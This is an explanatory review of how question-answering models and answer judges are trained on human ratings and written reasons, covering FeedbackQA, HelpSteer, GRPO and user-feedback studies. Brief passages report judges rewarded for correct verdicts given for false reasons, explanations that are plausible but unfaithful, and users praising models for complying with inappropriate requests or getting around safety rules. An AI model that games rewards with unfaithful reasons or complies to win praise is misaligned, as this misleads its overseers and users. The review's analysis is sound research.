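# Training question-answering models on human ratings and written reasons

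## Ratings, written reasons and two kinds of explanation

People who assess a question-answering system can give an answer a rating, which is a grade on a short scale, and a written reason, which is a sentence or two of free text explaining the grade. Researchers use both to train models that answer questions and models that assess answers. Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, were the first to collect both for a system that looks up its answers. Their dataset, FeedbackQA, covers official advice on the Covid-19 pandemic.

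One entry has a question about applying for a pandemic visa. The system returned a passage about visas for work in critical sectors. A reader rated the passage "bad", the lowest of four ratings, and wrote that it "does not answer the question" because it dealt with critical-sector work and left out the pandemic visa.

The written reason explains how the passage failed, which the rating alone does not. Two other entries are both rated "could be improved". In one, the reader thought the passage answered the question but wanted better grammar. In the other, the reader complained that the passage described the risks of going online but not how to protect against them. A model that learns only from the ratings gets the same signal from the poorly worded answer and the incomplete one.

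Li and colleagues wanted to use this data to make the system's answers more accurate and to train a model to write explanations that help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other, since a system can get better at picking passages without explaining anything, and a model can write excellent warnings about bad answers without improving the answers.

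### How a system arrives at an answer

FeedbackQA deals with retrieval-based question answering, in which the system draws its answers from a fixed collection of passages. The system turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, scores how similar each passage is to the question, and ranks the passages by score. The reader sees the top passages unedited. The usual measure of accuracy is precision at 1, the share of questions for which the top-ranked passage is correct.

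An extractive system copies the stretch of a document that answers the question, while a generative system composes its answer word by word. For example, one question in FeedbackQA is whether to wear gloves in public to prevent Covid-19. A retrieval system returns the World Health Organization's whole paragraph on gloves, and an extractive system copies only the clause advising against regular use. A generative system writes its own sentence, which may not agree with the organization's advice.

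How a system can use a written reason depends on whether it retrieves passages or generates answers. If a reader complains that a retrieved passage leaves something out, the system can't add the missing part. It can only rank a different passage higher, and the collection may not have one that contains what the reader wanted. A generative model can rewrite its answer to address the complaint.

### The judge and the answering model

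To produce the explanations in FeedbackQA, Li and colleagues trained a separate model from the one that finds the passages. This separate model reads a question and a candidate passage, and can produce both a rating and an explanation. A model that assesses answers this way is a judge, and its final output (here a rating, elsewhere often a choice between two answers) is its verdict. A judge that reorders the candidates found by a retrieval system is also a reranker. The model that supplies the answer is the answering model.

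For the question "Can students work in aged care?", the retrieval system returned a passage on the precautions care homes should take against infection. The judge explained that the passage covered those precautions but not whether students may work there, which anyone can check by reading the question and the passage. The judge did not explain why the system ranked the passage so highly, though overlapping vocabulary is a fair guess.

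Unlike a judge, an answering model explains its own answer. Suppose a generative model replies "yes, students can work in aged care" and then gives its reasons. If the answer is wrong, the gap in knowledge that caused the mistake can also affect the reasons, and the explanation may make the mistake more convincing. Evidence that training improved a judge's explanations is therefore weak evidence about an answering model's explanations of its own answers. The two are easy to confuse because papers call both "explanations".

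### Training on ratings and reasons

Judges and generative answering models usually start as pretrained language models, which have learned to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention John McCain, an internet gambling law and the governor of Florida. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its internal weights to make the desired text more probable. If the examples pair questions and answers with reasons people wrote, the model learns to write reasons in that style.

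In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and needs no example text to copy. Each output receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more probable. When the reward should reflect human preferences, developers often train a reward model first. In the basic recipe Lambert describes, they train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on preferences collected from people, and then optimize the language model to score higher on the reward model.

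The older type of reward model maps an answer directly to a number. A newer type, the generative reward model, writes a critique before giving a verdict, so it is a judge in the sense used above. *RightDiff* (2026) proposes a way to train such judges and describes the shift from bare scores to written assessments.

A rating is already close to a reward, but a written reason has to be turned into something a training algorithm can use, and some of it may get lost. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language as feedback and arranges the training methods by how much they compress it. They range from training the model on the full text of a critique together with a revised answer to reducing the critique to a single number.

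Much of the recent work on judges uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each input the model produces a group of outputs. The algorithm scores them all and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Other terms limit how much a single update can change the model.

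This example shows both the method and its main weakness for judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly preferred answer A, but its stated reason was that both answers were factually correct and A was better structured. The human critic had preferred A because B contained historical errors. Suppose a judge writes four assessments of this pair, and each earns 1 for choosing A or 0 for choosing B. The four assessments are invented, though the second is based on the real one.

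| Verdict | Reason given | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B gets the history wrong | 1 | +0.58 |
| A | Both are accurate, A is better structured | 1 | +0.58 |
| A | A is longer | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | B is easier to read | 0 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column. GRPO applies an output's advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in it, including those in the written reasons. So the false claim that both answers are accurate gets as much reinforcement as the sound criticism above it.

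Verdict-only training rewards a judge for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasons it gives. Wang and colleagues argue that it suits mathematics better than judging. A model rarely reaches the right answer to a hard calculation through bad reasoning, but a judge that picks between two answers at random is right half the time.

Another problem is that the model learns nothing from a group if all four assessments choose A or all four choose B. Every reward then equals the average, however much the reasons differ in quality. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains judges with the help of human critiques, treats the all-wrong groups as a lost opportunity, since their assessments may contain different and instructive mistakes.

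### Plausible, useful and faithful

An explanation can be good in several ways, and a training method may improve it in only one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. The explanations in FeedbackQA were meant to be useful, that is, to help a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one.

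Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that separates the two. It explains each output with a heat map, which marks the input words that supposedly mattered most. The system marks random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the silly ones, so they get better at spotting errors. The maps are therefore useful, even though by design they show nothing about how the model reached its output.

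Small changes to the system give the other combinations. If it marked content words every time, each map would look plausible, but readers would lose the clue about which outputs to trust. If the model instead relied on punctuation in both right and wrong outputs, and the maps showed this, they would be faithful but would neither convince readers nor help them with any particular answer. An engineer looking for faults in the model would still very much want those maps.

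Li and colleagues tested usefulness directly by having people grade answers with and without an explanation and comparing the grades with the original ratings. They also measured how much the graders agreed, but noted that agreement can mislead, since a bad explanation may lead every reader to the same mistake. Neither method measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

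A person who writes that a passage is off topic is describing the passage. They can't see the model's internal computation, so their written reason can't give the model an example of a faithful account of it. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly say that when systems learn to generate explanations from human-written ones, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose objectives may work against faithful self-explanation.

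Researchers can test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. But these tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, still describes validating faithfulness as an open question.

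The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *RightDiff*, for instance, uses the term "faithful evaluation" when discussing work that checks whether a judge's reasons are correct. One common check is rationale consistency, the share of a person's separate reasons that also appear in the model's list. A judge could list all of them and still have reached its verdict because one answer was longer. Its reasons would be correct, and probably useful to a reader, but they would not be faithful to how it reached the verdict.

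### Explanations before FeedbackQA

Researchers collected human explanations before 2022, but they built those collections around correct labels. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) started from a standard dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair reads "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Annotators saw this pair with its correct label, contradiction. They highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation, that holding a stick means using one's hands.

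The explanations varied in quality. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 and estimated the final error rate at 9.62%, and at almost 20% for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second. Writers had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one of the points they needed. Others filled in a template such as "just because" one sentence holds "doesn't mean" the other does, so the researchers had 11% of the explanations redone.

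In an experiment relevant to the problem with verdict-only training, Camburu and colleagues trained a network on only the second sentence of each pair in the dataset, which should have made the task impossible. It still got 66% of the labels right, because certain words tend to go with certain labels. When they trained the same kind of network to write explanations, only about 7% were correct. Such explanations are much harder to guess than labels, so they are a better test of whether a model has dealt with the question at all.

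CoS-E, released in 2019, also collected highlighted words and free-text explanations, this time for multiple-choice commonsense questions. In both datasets, people explained answers already known to be right, and neither dataset involved a deployed system.

A model trained on such data gets examples of arguments for a label but no examples of objections to one. Camburu and colleagues' own models show the effect. In one test pair, the first sentence mentioned facing the camera. A model missed this, chose the wrong label, and explained its own answer in a way that would have been fine if the label had been right. The explanation gave a reader no hint of the error.

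When people comment on what a system returned, the data includes objections as well as approval. A judge needs examples of both if its explanations are to differ between good answers and bad ones. The data also includes the system's own errors, such as the passage about the wrong visa, which is easier to mistake for a good answer than a randomly chosen passage would be. The drawback is that the people writing the reasons have no correct label to explain. Each person has to decide how good the answer is before giving a reason, and two people may judge the same passage differently.

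## How ratings and written reasons are collected

Li and colleagues built FeedbackQA in two stages because they needed a working system before people could comment on its answers. They began with Covid-19 pages from the World Health Organization and from public agencies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some pages were lists of frequently asked questions, which already pair questions with answers. For the rest, the researchers extracted passages and hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write questions about them at $0.20 each. They then trained a separate retrieval system for each source.

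In the second stage, crowdworkers saw a question with the system's top two passages. They rated each passage "excellent", "good", "could be improved" or "bad", and wrote a reason for the rating. Three workers assessed each pair of question and passage, for $0.40 per response. To select workers, the researchers asked applicants to rate some pairs that the researchers had already rated, and hired those whose ratings most closely matched their own. This tested applicants' ratings but not their ability to write a reason. It also made the dataset more uniform, since applicants who often disagreed with the researchers were unlikely to be hired.

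FeedbackQA has 27,722 questions, 2,951 passages and 9,434 feedback items. The researchers collected no feedback on the Canadian pages so that they could test whether feedback on some sources helps with a source that has none. An item is probably a question-passage pair with all its workers' responses, because the training formula counts several ratings per item, and for three of the four sources the number of items isn't divisible by three, as it would be if each pair's three responses were counted separately. If so, the dataset has about 28,000 written reasons, and the workers earned about $11,000 for them.

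### What the reasons contain

Li and colleagues checked a sample of 100 reasons for four kinds of content: a general review, such as a remark that the passage answers the question directly, and summaries of what was useful, irrelevant or missing. Nearly all the reasons included some review. For the top two ratings, people mostly added a summary of the useful part. For "bad" they pointed to what was wrong or missing, and for "could be improved" they wrote a mixture of these.

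The review mostly repeats the rating, so most of the information that a written reason adds is in the summaries. For example, one worker found a passage adequate but "sparse" because the question was about everything one could do for elderly people during the pandemic. A developer who read this would know to look for a broader passage.

Li and colleagues had the questions written in advance, each from a particular passage, because each source has several hundred passages and the workers judging them would have struggled to think of questions that covered the range. They describe the result as a simulation of deployment. The task is easier than real use in one respect, because every question has an answer somewhere in the collection. Unlike real users, the paid workers don't need the answers themselves, but they have time to read the passages and an incentive to explain their ratings.

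### Longer reasons from specialists

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA took requests from two collections of real chatbot conversations and had language models produce two responses to each. Three to five annotators then assessed the responses and wrote 50 to 250 words about each one. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part. Science and programming tasks went to people with relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience as a software engineer. Annotators could check facts online but could not use language models.

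Every assessment had to open by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. This opening is in effect a rating on a five-level scale, and the rest is the written reason. A model that learns to write these assessments therefore also learns to give ratings. Wang and colleagues used the data to train one model that criticizes responses and another that revises them.

The assessments average 438 characters, or roughly 70 words, which is close to the minimum. Those about programming are the longest, at 519 characters, and those about requests in languages other than English are the shortest, at 339. Wang and colleagues think this is because annotators can find specific faults when they check code, while the multilingual requests tended to be simple and needed little fact-checking.

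Annotators could review both responses before finalizing their written feedback on either. The researchers say this prevents overly harsh feedback about minor problems. It may also make an answer's rating depend on the answer next to it. The same could be true in FeedbackQA, where workers saw the top two passages together.

### What the disagreement filter removes

When annotators disagreed about a response, Wang and colleagues kept only the three whose helpfulness judgements were closest. If those three still differed widely, for instance if one chose "perfectly" and another "slightly", the researchers dropped the item.

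Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe the same method for an earlier dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers discarded a comparison if its three closest answers spanned more than two points. For example, if four people answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the comparison would be discarded. This filter removed 10% of the comparisons and raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

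Some of that rise in agreement comes from the filtering itself. Keeping the three closest answers and discarding the most scattered cases would make even random answers appear to agree more. The higher figure describes the remaining data and is poor evidence that the annotators understood the task in the same way.

Wang and colleagues justify the filter for HelpSteer3 by what they saw in the early feedback. When one annotator found a response slightly helpful and four found it perfectly helpful, the one tended to be mistaken. They give no count, and a study of the group's earlier data gives a different picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, recovered the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2, including those that the filter had removed. Several of them had worked on HelpSteer2 themselves. In 24% of the comparisons, annotators had disagreed about which response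 was better. The researchers then read a sample of these and noted the likely causes, often more than one per case:

| Likely cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2 | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 44% |
| Format | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 24% |
| Unclear request | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% |

In a similar dataset, MultiPref, annotators compared two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Preferring either one isn't a mistake, but if four people like the detail and one doesn't, the filter treats the fifth person's preference as noise.

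Errors are harder to handle because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they can be difficult to detect, so annotators may disagree only because some of them missed one. Suppose four people accept an answer about the French Revolution, and a fifth looks up a date and finds that it is wrong. The fifth person's written reason is the most valuable of the five, but the filter deletes it. In other cases, the fifth person misreads the answer and complains about an error that isn't there.

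The filter compares only the helpfulness judgements, so it removes careless readers, people with unusual tastes and people who checked more carefully than the others, without recording how many there were of each. The written reasons could help to separate these groups, because a complaint about length is easy to tell from a complaint about a false date. The percentages from HelpSteer2 may not hold for HelpSteer3, where the annotators wrote much longer assessments and many were specialists, but the method doesn't separate the groups in either dataset.

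One alternative is to keep every rating, as Li and colleagues did in FeedbackQA. They trained their model on the proportions of the ratings, so two votes for "good" and one for "bad" became a target of two thirds and one third. Keeping every rating may not be enough for other kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on every individual judgement, favored one response about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. They got better results from a model that predicts a range of scores for each response.

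Disagreement can also come from the way a company trains its annotators. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), multiple annotators compared each pair of responses and justified their choices in 10 to 50 words. Annotators working for the contractor Scale AI often called a response "better" or "much better", while those working for another contractor, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". The contractors may have trained their annotators differently, but Translated handled all the multilingual requests, and the responses to these may simply have differed less.

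### Feedback from people who wanted the answer

Li and colleagues expected feedback from real users to be relatively cheap, because people who need information are already using the system and may want to improve it. In *Ai2 Scholar QA*, Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) counted the ratings users gave their free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which answers scientific questions with reports of about 2,400 words that cite their sources. In nine weeks, 8,219 visitors asked 30,200 questions and left 2,433 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, about eight for every hundred questions. Of these ratings, 85% were positive.

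Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) later found a lower rate of feedback in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*. In logs from the same tool and a companion that searches for papers, users gave a thumbs rating to fewer than 2% of the results. Clicks on the cited papers were a better predictor of whether someone would come back than the ratings were, so the researchers used clicks as their main measure of success. With so few people responding, 85% approval could reflect who chooses to rate as much as how good the reports are.

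The written comments are more informative. Singh and colleagues read 383 that were neutral or negative. The most common comment was a request for more detail, followed by complaints about wrong or missing references and about reports that missed the point of the question. One reader checked the first citation and found that it was about cholesterol in rabbits, not rats. Another asked about mobilization techniques and received a report on exercise therapy. A paid annotator without the right background could easily have missed either problem.

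Other comments are harder to use. One reader liked the structure but wanted articles from top journals, a preference the question may never have mentioned. Haddad and colleagues found that feedback often resembled a follow-up instruction, such as "add a historical component". A person can write that about a good report, so treating it as a low rating would be a mistake.

In ordinary chats, people often give feedback in their next message, but estimates of how common this is vary widely. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a count that found feedback in just under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations, some of it as brief as "wrong". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. The two figures measure different things because Liu and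 colleagues counted messages, not conversations, and counted a rephrased request as negative feedback. Many of their conversations also came from an earlier study that had picked out examples of feedback.

By that definition, most feedback in chats is negative, whereas most thumbs ratings for Scholar QA are positive. A developer who collected only chat feedback would think people were much less satisfied than one who collected only thumbs ratings.

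Liu and colleagues found that chat requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised a model for going along with inappropriate requests, and some encouraged it to try to get around its safety rules. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would reinforce its compliance with such requests.

Feedback is also hard to find. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick it out of whole conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had labeled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it selected were not feedback. The researchers agreed with each other fairly well on what counted as feedback (a kappa of 0.70) but less well on its type (0.60).

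They concluded that user feedback was a noisy training signal, and they got mixed results when they used its content. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attributed much of this to the evaluation. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges frequently preferred the revisions that hadn't fixed it. Both findings can be true, because a comment can help a lot in repairing the answer it is about and still do little to improve a model's answers to other questions.

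### How the system's explanation changes the feedback

Better interfaces can draw out better feedback. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users about what stops them from giving feedback, and grouped the obstacles under common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability is a difficulty in question answering because people tend to ask about things they don't know. The researchers built a version of the ChatGPT interface with six aids aimed at these obstacles. The aids led to more frequent and higher-quality feedback in a test where 20 people used the interface both with and without them.

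*What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the format of a model's explanation affects how much people's feedback helps. The model reads a passage, writes an explanation, and then answers the question using only that explanation, so the answer can change if someone corrects the explanation.

The researchers compared five formats:

- quoted sentences from the passage, with unclear references filled in
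- an annotated report, which quotes phrases and comments on each
- a step-by-step plan made of fixed operations, such as extracting the relevant sentences
- a series of smaller questions with answers
- a decision tree of yes-or-no questions

The study used 98 general reading questions and 111 medical ones that the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had answered wrongly in all five formats. Annotators saw all five explanations of a question in random order. For each explanation, they identified where the error was, what type it was and what was wrong, then suggested a correction without giving away the answer. People working in healthcare annotated the medical questions. This produced 1,045 pieces of feedback. The model used each piece to revise its explanation and then answered again. Since every original answer was wrong, the final accuracy is the share of answers that the feedback corrected.

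| Format of the explanation | General questions repaired | Medical questions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted sentences | 29.7% | 15.0% |
| Annotated report | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| Step-by-step plan | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Smaller questions | 36.5% | 14.3% |
| Decision tree | 37.5% | 17.1% |

On the general questions, the four formats that show some reasoning did similarly well, and quotations alone did worse. On the medical questions, the annotated report did best and the plan did worst. Annotators found quotations the easiest format to comment on, perhaps because missing information is easy to describe, but how easy it was to give feedback didn't match how much the feedback helped.

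The published examples suggest that the format had more effect on the model's revision than on what people wrote. One medical question was whether a lack of vitamin D is related to a joint disorder. The study in the passage had no control group, and the annotator's suggestions for all five explanations raised this. Malaviya and colleagues note that the point is easy to make in an annotated report, which has room for free comments, but hard to express in a plan that allows only fixed operations.

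Even when the model incorporated the feedback, its answer often stayed wrong. With quoted sentences, 71% of the revised medical explanations incorporated the annotator's feedback, but only 15% led to the right answer. The revised answer may therefore give no evidence that a criticism was sound, even when it was and the model incorporated it.

In a second study, 84 people looked at correct answers and rated how well each format helped them understand the model's reasoning and how much they would trust the answer. The annotated report scored well on both. Because all the answers were correct, the study doesn't show whether the format would also make people trust wrong ones.

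The recorded average times for feedback this detailed range from about six to eight minutes per explanation, or $1.60 to $2.10 at the study's rate of $15 an hour. FeedbackQA's $0.40 would pay for about a minute and a half at that rate. Wang and colleagues don't give a price for HelpSteer3, where pay varied with the project, the person's skills and the local cost of living.

Collecting a reason can cost much less when the person is already giving a rating than when it is collected separately. In *ER-Test* (2022), which concerns a simpler task, workers earned $0.25 for labeling a text, $0.30 for marking the words that justified a label and $0.35 for doing both. Marking added only $0.10 to the price of labeling because the workers had already read the text. Writing a sentence takes longer than marking a few words, but someone who has just rated an answer has also already read it.

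## Using ratings to pick better answers

Li and colleagues used the FeedbackQA ratings to train a reranker. They kept it separate from the retrieval system so that developers could replace one and keep the other. They also trained a version that writes an explanation before rating, but they used the rating-only version for their main accuracy results because it did slightly better in preliminary tests.

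### How the reranker works

The retrieval system turns its similarity scores into probabilities, one for each passage in the collection, which add up to 1. The five most probable passages go to the reranker, which Li and colleagues built from BART, a pretrained language model. The reranker takes the question and one passage as a single text and outputs four probabilities, one for each rating from "bad" to "excellent".

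Training moves these probabilities toward the proportions of the workers' votes. Suppose these are 2/3 for "excellent", 1/3 for "good" and 0 for the other two ratings. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With p for the workers' share of votes and q for the reranker's prediction, it is:

loss = sum over the four ratings of p × log(p ÷ q)

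If the reranker gives "excellent" a probability of 0.60 and "good" 0.30, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives them 0.20 and 0.30, the loss is about 0.84. The loss is zero only when the prediction matches the votes exactly, so it stays above zero if the reranker puts nearly all its probability on one rating for a passage on which people disagreed.

The formula treats the ratings as unordered categories. If all three workers choose "excellent", a reranker that gives "excellent" a probability of 0.1 has the same loss whether it puts the remaining 0.9 on "good" or on "bad".

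To rank the five passages, Li and colleagues added two probabilities:

score = retrieval system's probability for the passage + reranker's probability of "excellent"

Take the question about whether students can work in aged care. The second passage and all the numbers here are invented:

| Passage | Retrieval system | "Excellent" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions in care homes | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
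| Work rules for students | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The retrieval system alone would put the care-home passage first, but adding the reranker swaps the two. If the retrieval system had given them 0.90 and 0.05, the combined scores would be 0.95 and 0.45, and the wrong passage would stay on top. The reranker has the most influence when the retrieval scores are close, and it can't help if the right passage isn't among the five.

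The score also ignores how the reranker divides the remaining probability among the three lower ratings. Li and colleagues tried the average predicted rating instead, counting "bad" as 0 and "excellent" as 3, but the probability of "excellent" worked better. The two scores can rank passages differently. A passage that everyone finds "good" has a higher average than one that half of people find "excellent" and half find "bad", but a lower probability of "excellent". Precision at 1 counts only one passage per question as correct, which may be why it helps to look for the best passage rather than just an acceptable one.

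### How much the ratings helped

A reranker might raise accuracy even without feedback, because it adds a second model that reads the question and passage together. Li and colleagues therefore trained a control reranker on the original pairs of questions and passages, labeling each correct passage "excellent" and randomly chosen passages "bad". If the feedback reranker did no better than this one, the ratings would have added nothing beyond the original data.

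They tested the rerankers on two retrieval systems. Crowdworkers had given feedback on the first, built from a pretrained model called BERT. The second was a stronger system built from BART, and nobody had given feedback on its answers. The scores are precision at 1 in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Reranker | BERT system | BART system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.75 | 67.42 |
| Control, trained on the original data | 65.98 | 68.33 |
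| Trained on feedback | 66.59 | 69.12 |
| Trained on both | 67.97 | 70.10 |

With the BART system, the reranker trained on feedback added 1.70 points and the control reranker added 0.91, so more than half of the gain did not require ratings. The remaining 0.79 points are statistically significant but amount to about eight more correct answers per thousand questions. With the BERT system, the difference between the two rerankers was smaller and not significant. On both systems, training on both kinds of data gave significantly better results than training on either kind alone, so each seems to contain useful information that the other lacks.

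One explanation is that the feedback covers the retrieval system's own plausible mistakes, while the control's random passages are easy to reject. But when Li and colleagues used the retrieval system's top choices as the "bad" examples, the control did slightly worse, perhaps because some of those passages were decent answers that weren't the official one. Human raters, unlike automatic labels, can distinguish decent alternatives from plausible mistakes.

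On questions about World Health Organization (WHO) pages, the BERT system's reported accuracy fell from 81.19 to 77.05 with the feedback reranker, and the other two rerankers also scored below 81.19. This fall may not be real. Without a reranker, the BERT system's test scores for all five sources match, to two decimal places, its scores on the validation questions, a separate set used for choosing between models. Two different sets of questions would almost never produce identical scores for every source, so one row of scores is probably a copying error.

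The error appears to be in the test scores. Each score is an average of three runs, so only certain percentages are possible. The other seven WHO test scores all fit three runs of 183 questions. For example, 77.05% is 423 correct answers out of 549. No whole number of correct answers out of 549 gives 81.19%, but 246 out of 303 does, and the other WHO validation scores all fit three runs of 101 questions.

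If so, the BERT system's true test score without a reranker is unknown, and both its overall gain of 1.84 points and its fall on WHO questions are unreliable. The comparisons between rerankers still hold, because they don't depend on that score. The BART system gives a safer estimate of the gain, since its test and validation scores differ. On WHO questions, feedback raised BART's accuracy from 81.97 to 82.51, which is one more correct answer per run.

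There was no feedback on the Canadian questions, but the feedback reranker still raised the BART system's score on them from 82.49 to 84.38. The control raised it only to 82.76, although the original data has thousands of Canadian questions. (The BERT system's score rose from 81.49 to 83.74, but the first figure is one of the doubtful ones.) So the reranker apparently learned something general about what makes a passage a good answer. But the Canadian pages were also about Covid-19, so this is weak evidence that it would help on another subject.

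Replacing BERT with BART raised accuracy on the validation questions by about four points, more than twice what feedback then added to the BART system on the test questions. A developer who could do only one would gain more from upgrading the retrieval system. But Li and colleagues had already paid for the feedback when the stronger system became available, and the feedback still improved its accuracy.

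### Feedback as a reward over several rounds

A reranker leaves the underlying system unchanged, but each rating can also be treated as a reward and used to update the system itself. Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) tried this in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, using feedback simulated from existing labeled data. Systems initially trained on few examples improved greatly.

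Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, then used ratings from people. Crowdworkers chose a Wikipedia topic and an aspect of it, such as "Saladin" and "Death", and asked a question they didn't know the answer to, without seeing the text. The system either copied an answer from the relevant paragraph or replied that the paragraph didn't contain one. The crowdworker then saw the paragraph, with any answer marked, and rated the response "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong".

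The researchers converted this feedback into rewards for two separate decisions, whether the paragraph contains an answer and, if so, which words to copy:

| Decision | "Correct" | "Partially correct" | "Wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| There is an answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy these words | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

One person asked what percentage of people in Reno are White. The paragraph gave the figure as 74.2%, but the system replied that the paragraph had no answer. The person chose "wrong", so the system's first decision, whether the paragraph had an answer, earned −1. If the system had copied the wrong number instead, that decision would have earned 0, because "wrong" could then mean either that the system picked the wrong words or that it should have declined to answer. Gao and colleagues set these values by hand after pilot studies. They made the penalty for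 wrongly declining large because their models had tended to decline too often.

The system learns only about the answer it gave, since nobody rates the alternatives. Each update raises or lowers the probability of a decision in proportion to its reward, multiplied by this ratio:

probability of the decision now ÷ probability when the person saw it

As the system becomes less likely to give a bad answer, the ratio shrinks and the negative reward has less effect, which keeps it from lowering the answer's probability without limit.

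The initial system was trained on only 512 labeled examples. Gao and colleagues then ran nine rounds of about 200 interactions each, and after every round they updated the system on a mixture of new and old feedback. The study took 1,831 interactions and cost $3,330. The share of answers that people called "correct" rose from 47.7% to 69.4%. The researchers also asked some people to answer their own question instead of rating the system, and used these answers as a test set. On this test set, the system's F1 score, which measures word overlap with people's answers, rose from 39.2 to 66.6 out of 100.

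Most of that improvement came from learning when not to answer. Between 35% and 40% of the test questions had no answer in the paragraph, but the initial system declined to answer only 5.5% of the time. Its score on the unanswerable questions rose from 12.5 to 74.1, with most of the gain in the first round. On questions that did have an answer, it rose from 55.4 to 62. Given the proportions of the two kinds of question, the unanswerable ones account for about 85% of the total gain. FeedbackQA couldn't have shown this effect, because all its questions have an answer in the collection.

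People might also have learned to ask easier questions as the study went on. To check, Gao and colleagues brought back the initial system in the ninth round and randomly assigned people to either it or the updated system. People rated 47.9% of the initial system's answers "correct", almost the same as in the first round, so the improvement came from the system.

The feedback didn't have to be very clean. In a sample of 100 interactions from the first round, 18% of the feedback was noisy. The researchers removed only workers who were clearly abusing the task, for example by asking the same question every time.

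Collecting feedback over several rounds also helped. A system that learned from about 800 interactions in a single round scored 56.6, while one that learned from a similar number over four rounds scored 64.3. The single-round system still declined to answer too rarely, because all its feedback was about the initial system, which hardly ever declined and so gave people few chances to respond to it doing so. Gao and colleagues faced the same problem when they started from a system trained on news articles, whose training questions all had answers. They made it decline a random 10% of questions in the first round so that it would get some feedback on declining. It became the best system in that comparison, possibly because it had started with far more training data.

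The participants were paid and cooperative, and they could check each answer against a short paragraph. Gao and colleagues didn't test the system with users who try to sabotage it, and they say it is unclear how often real users would give feedback or how carefully they would check answers.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Companies that run chatbots have far more ratings, but these often reflect whether people enjoyed a response more than whether it was right. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, which users can add to a message by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of messages get one.

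The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They increased the share of messages with hearts to 10% so that the model would have enough positive examples. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example. Such a message could be an excellent answer that the user moved on from without giving it a heart, whereas a "bad" rating in FeedbackQA means that someone read the passage and disliked it.

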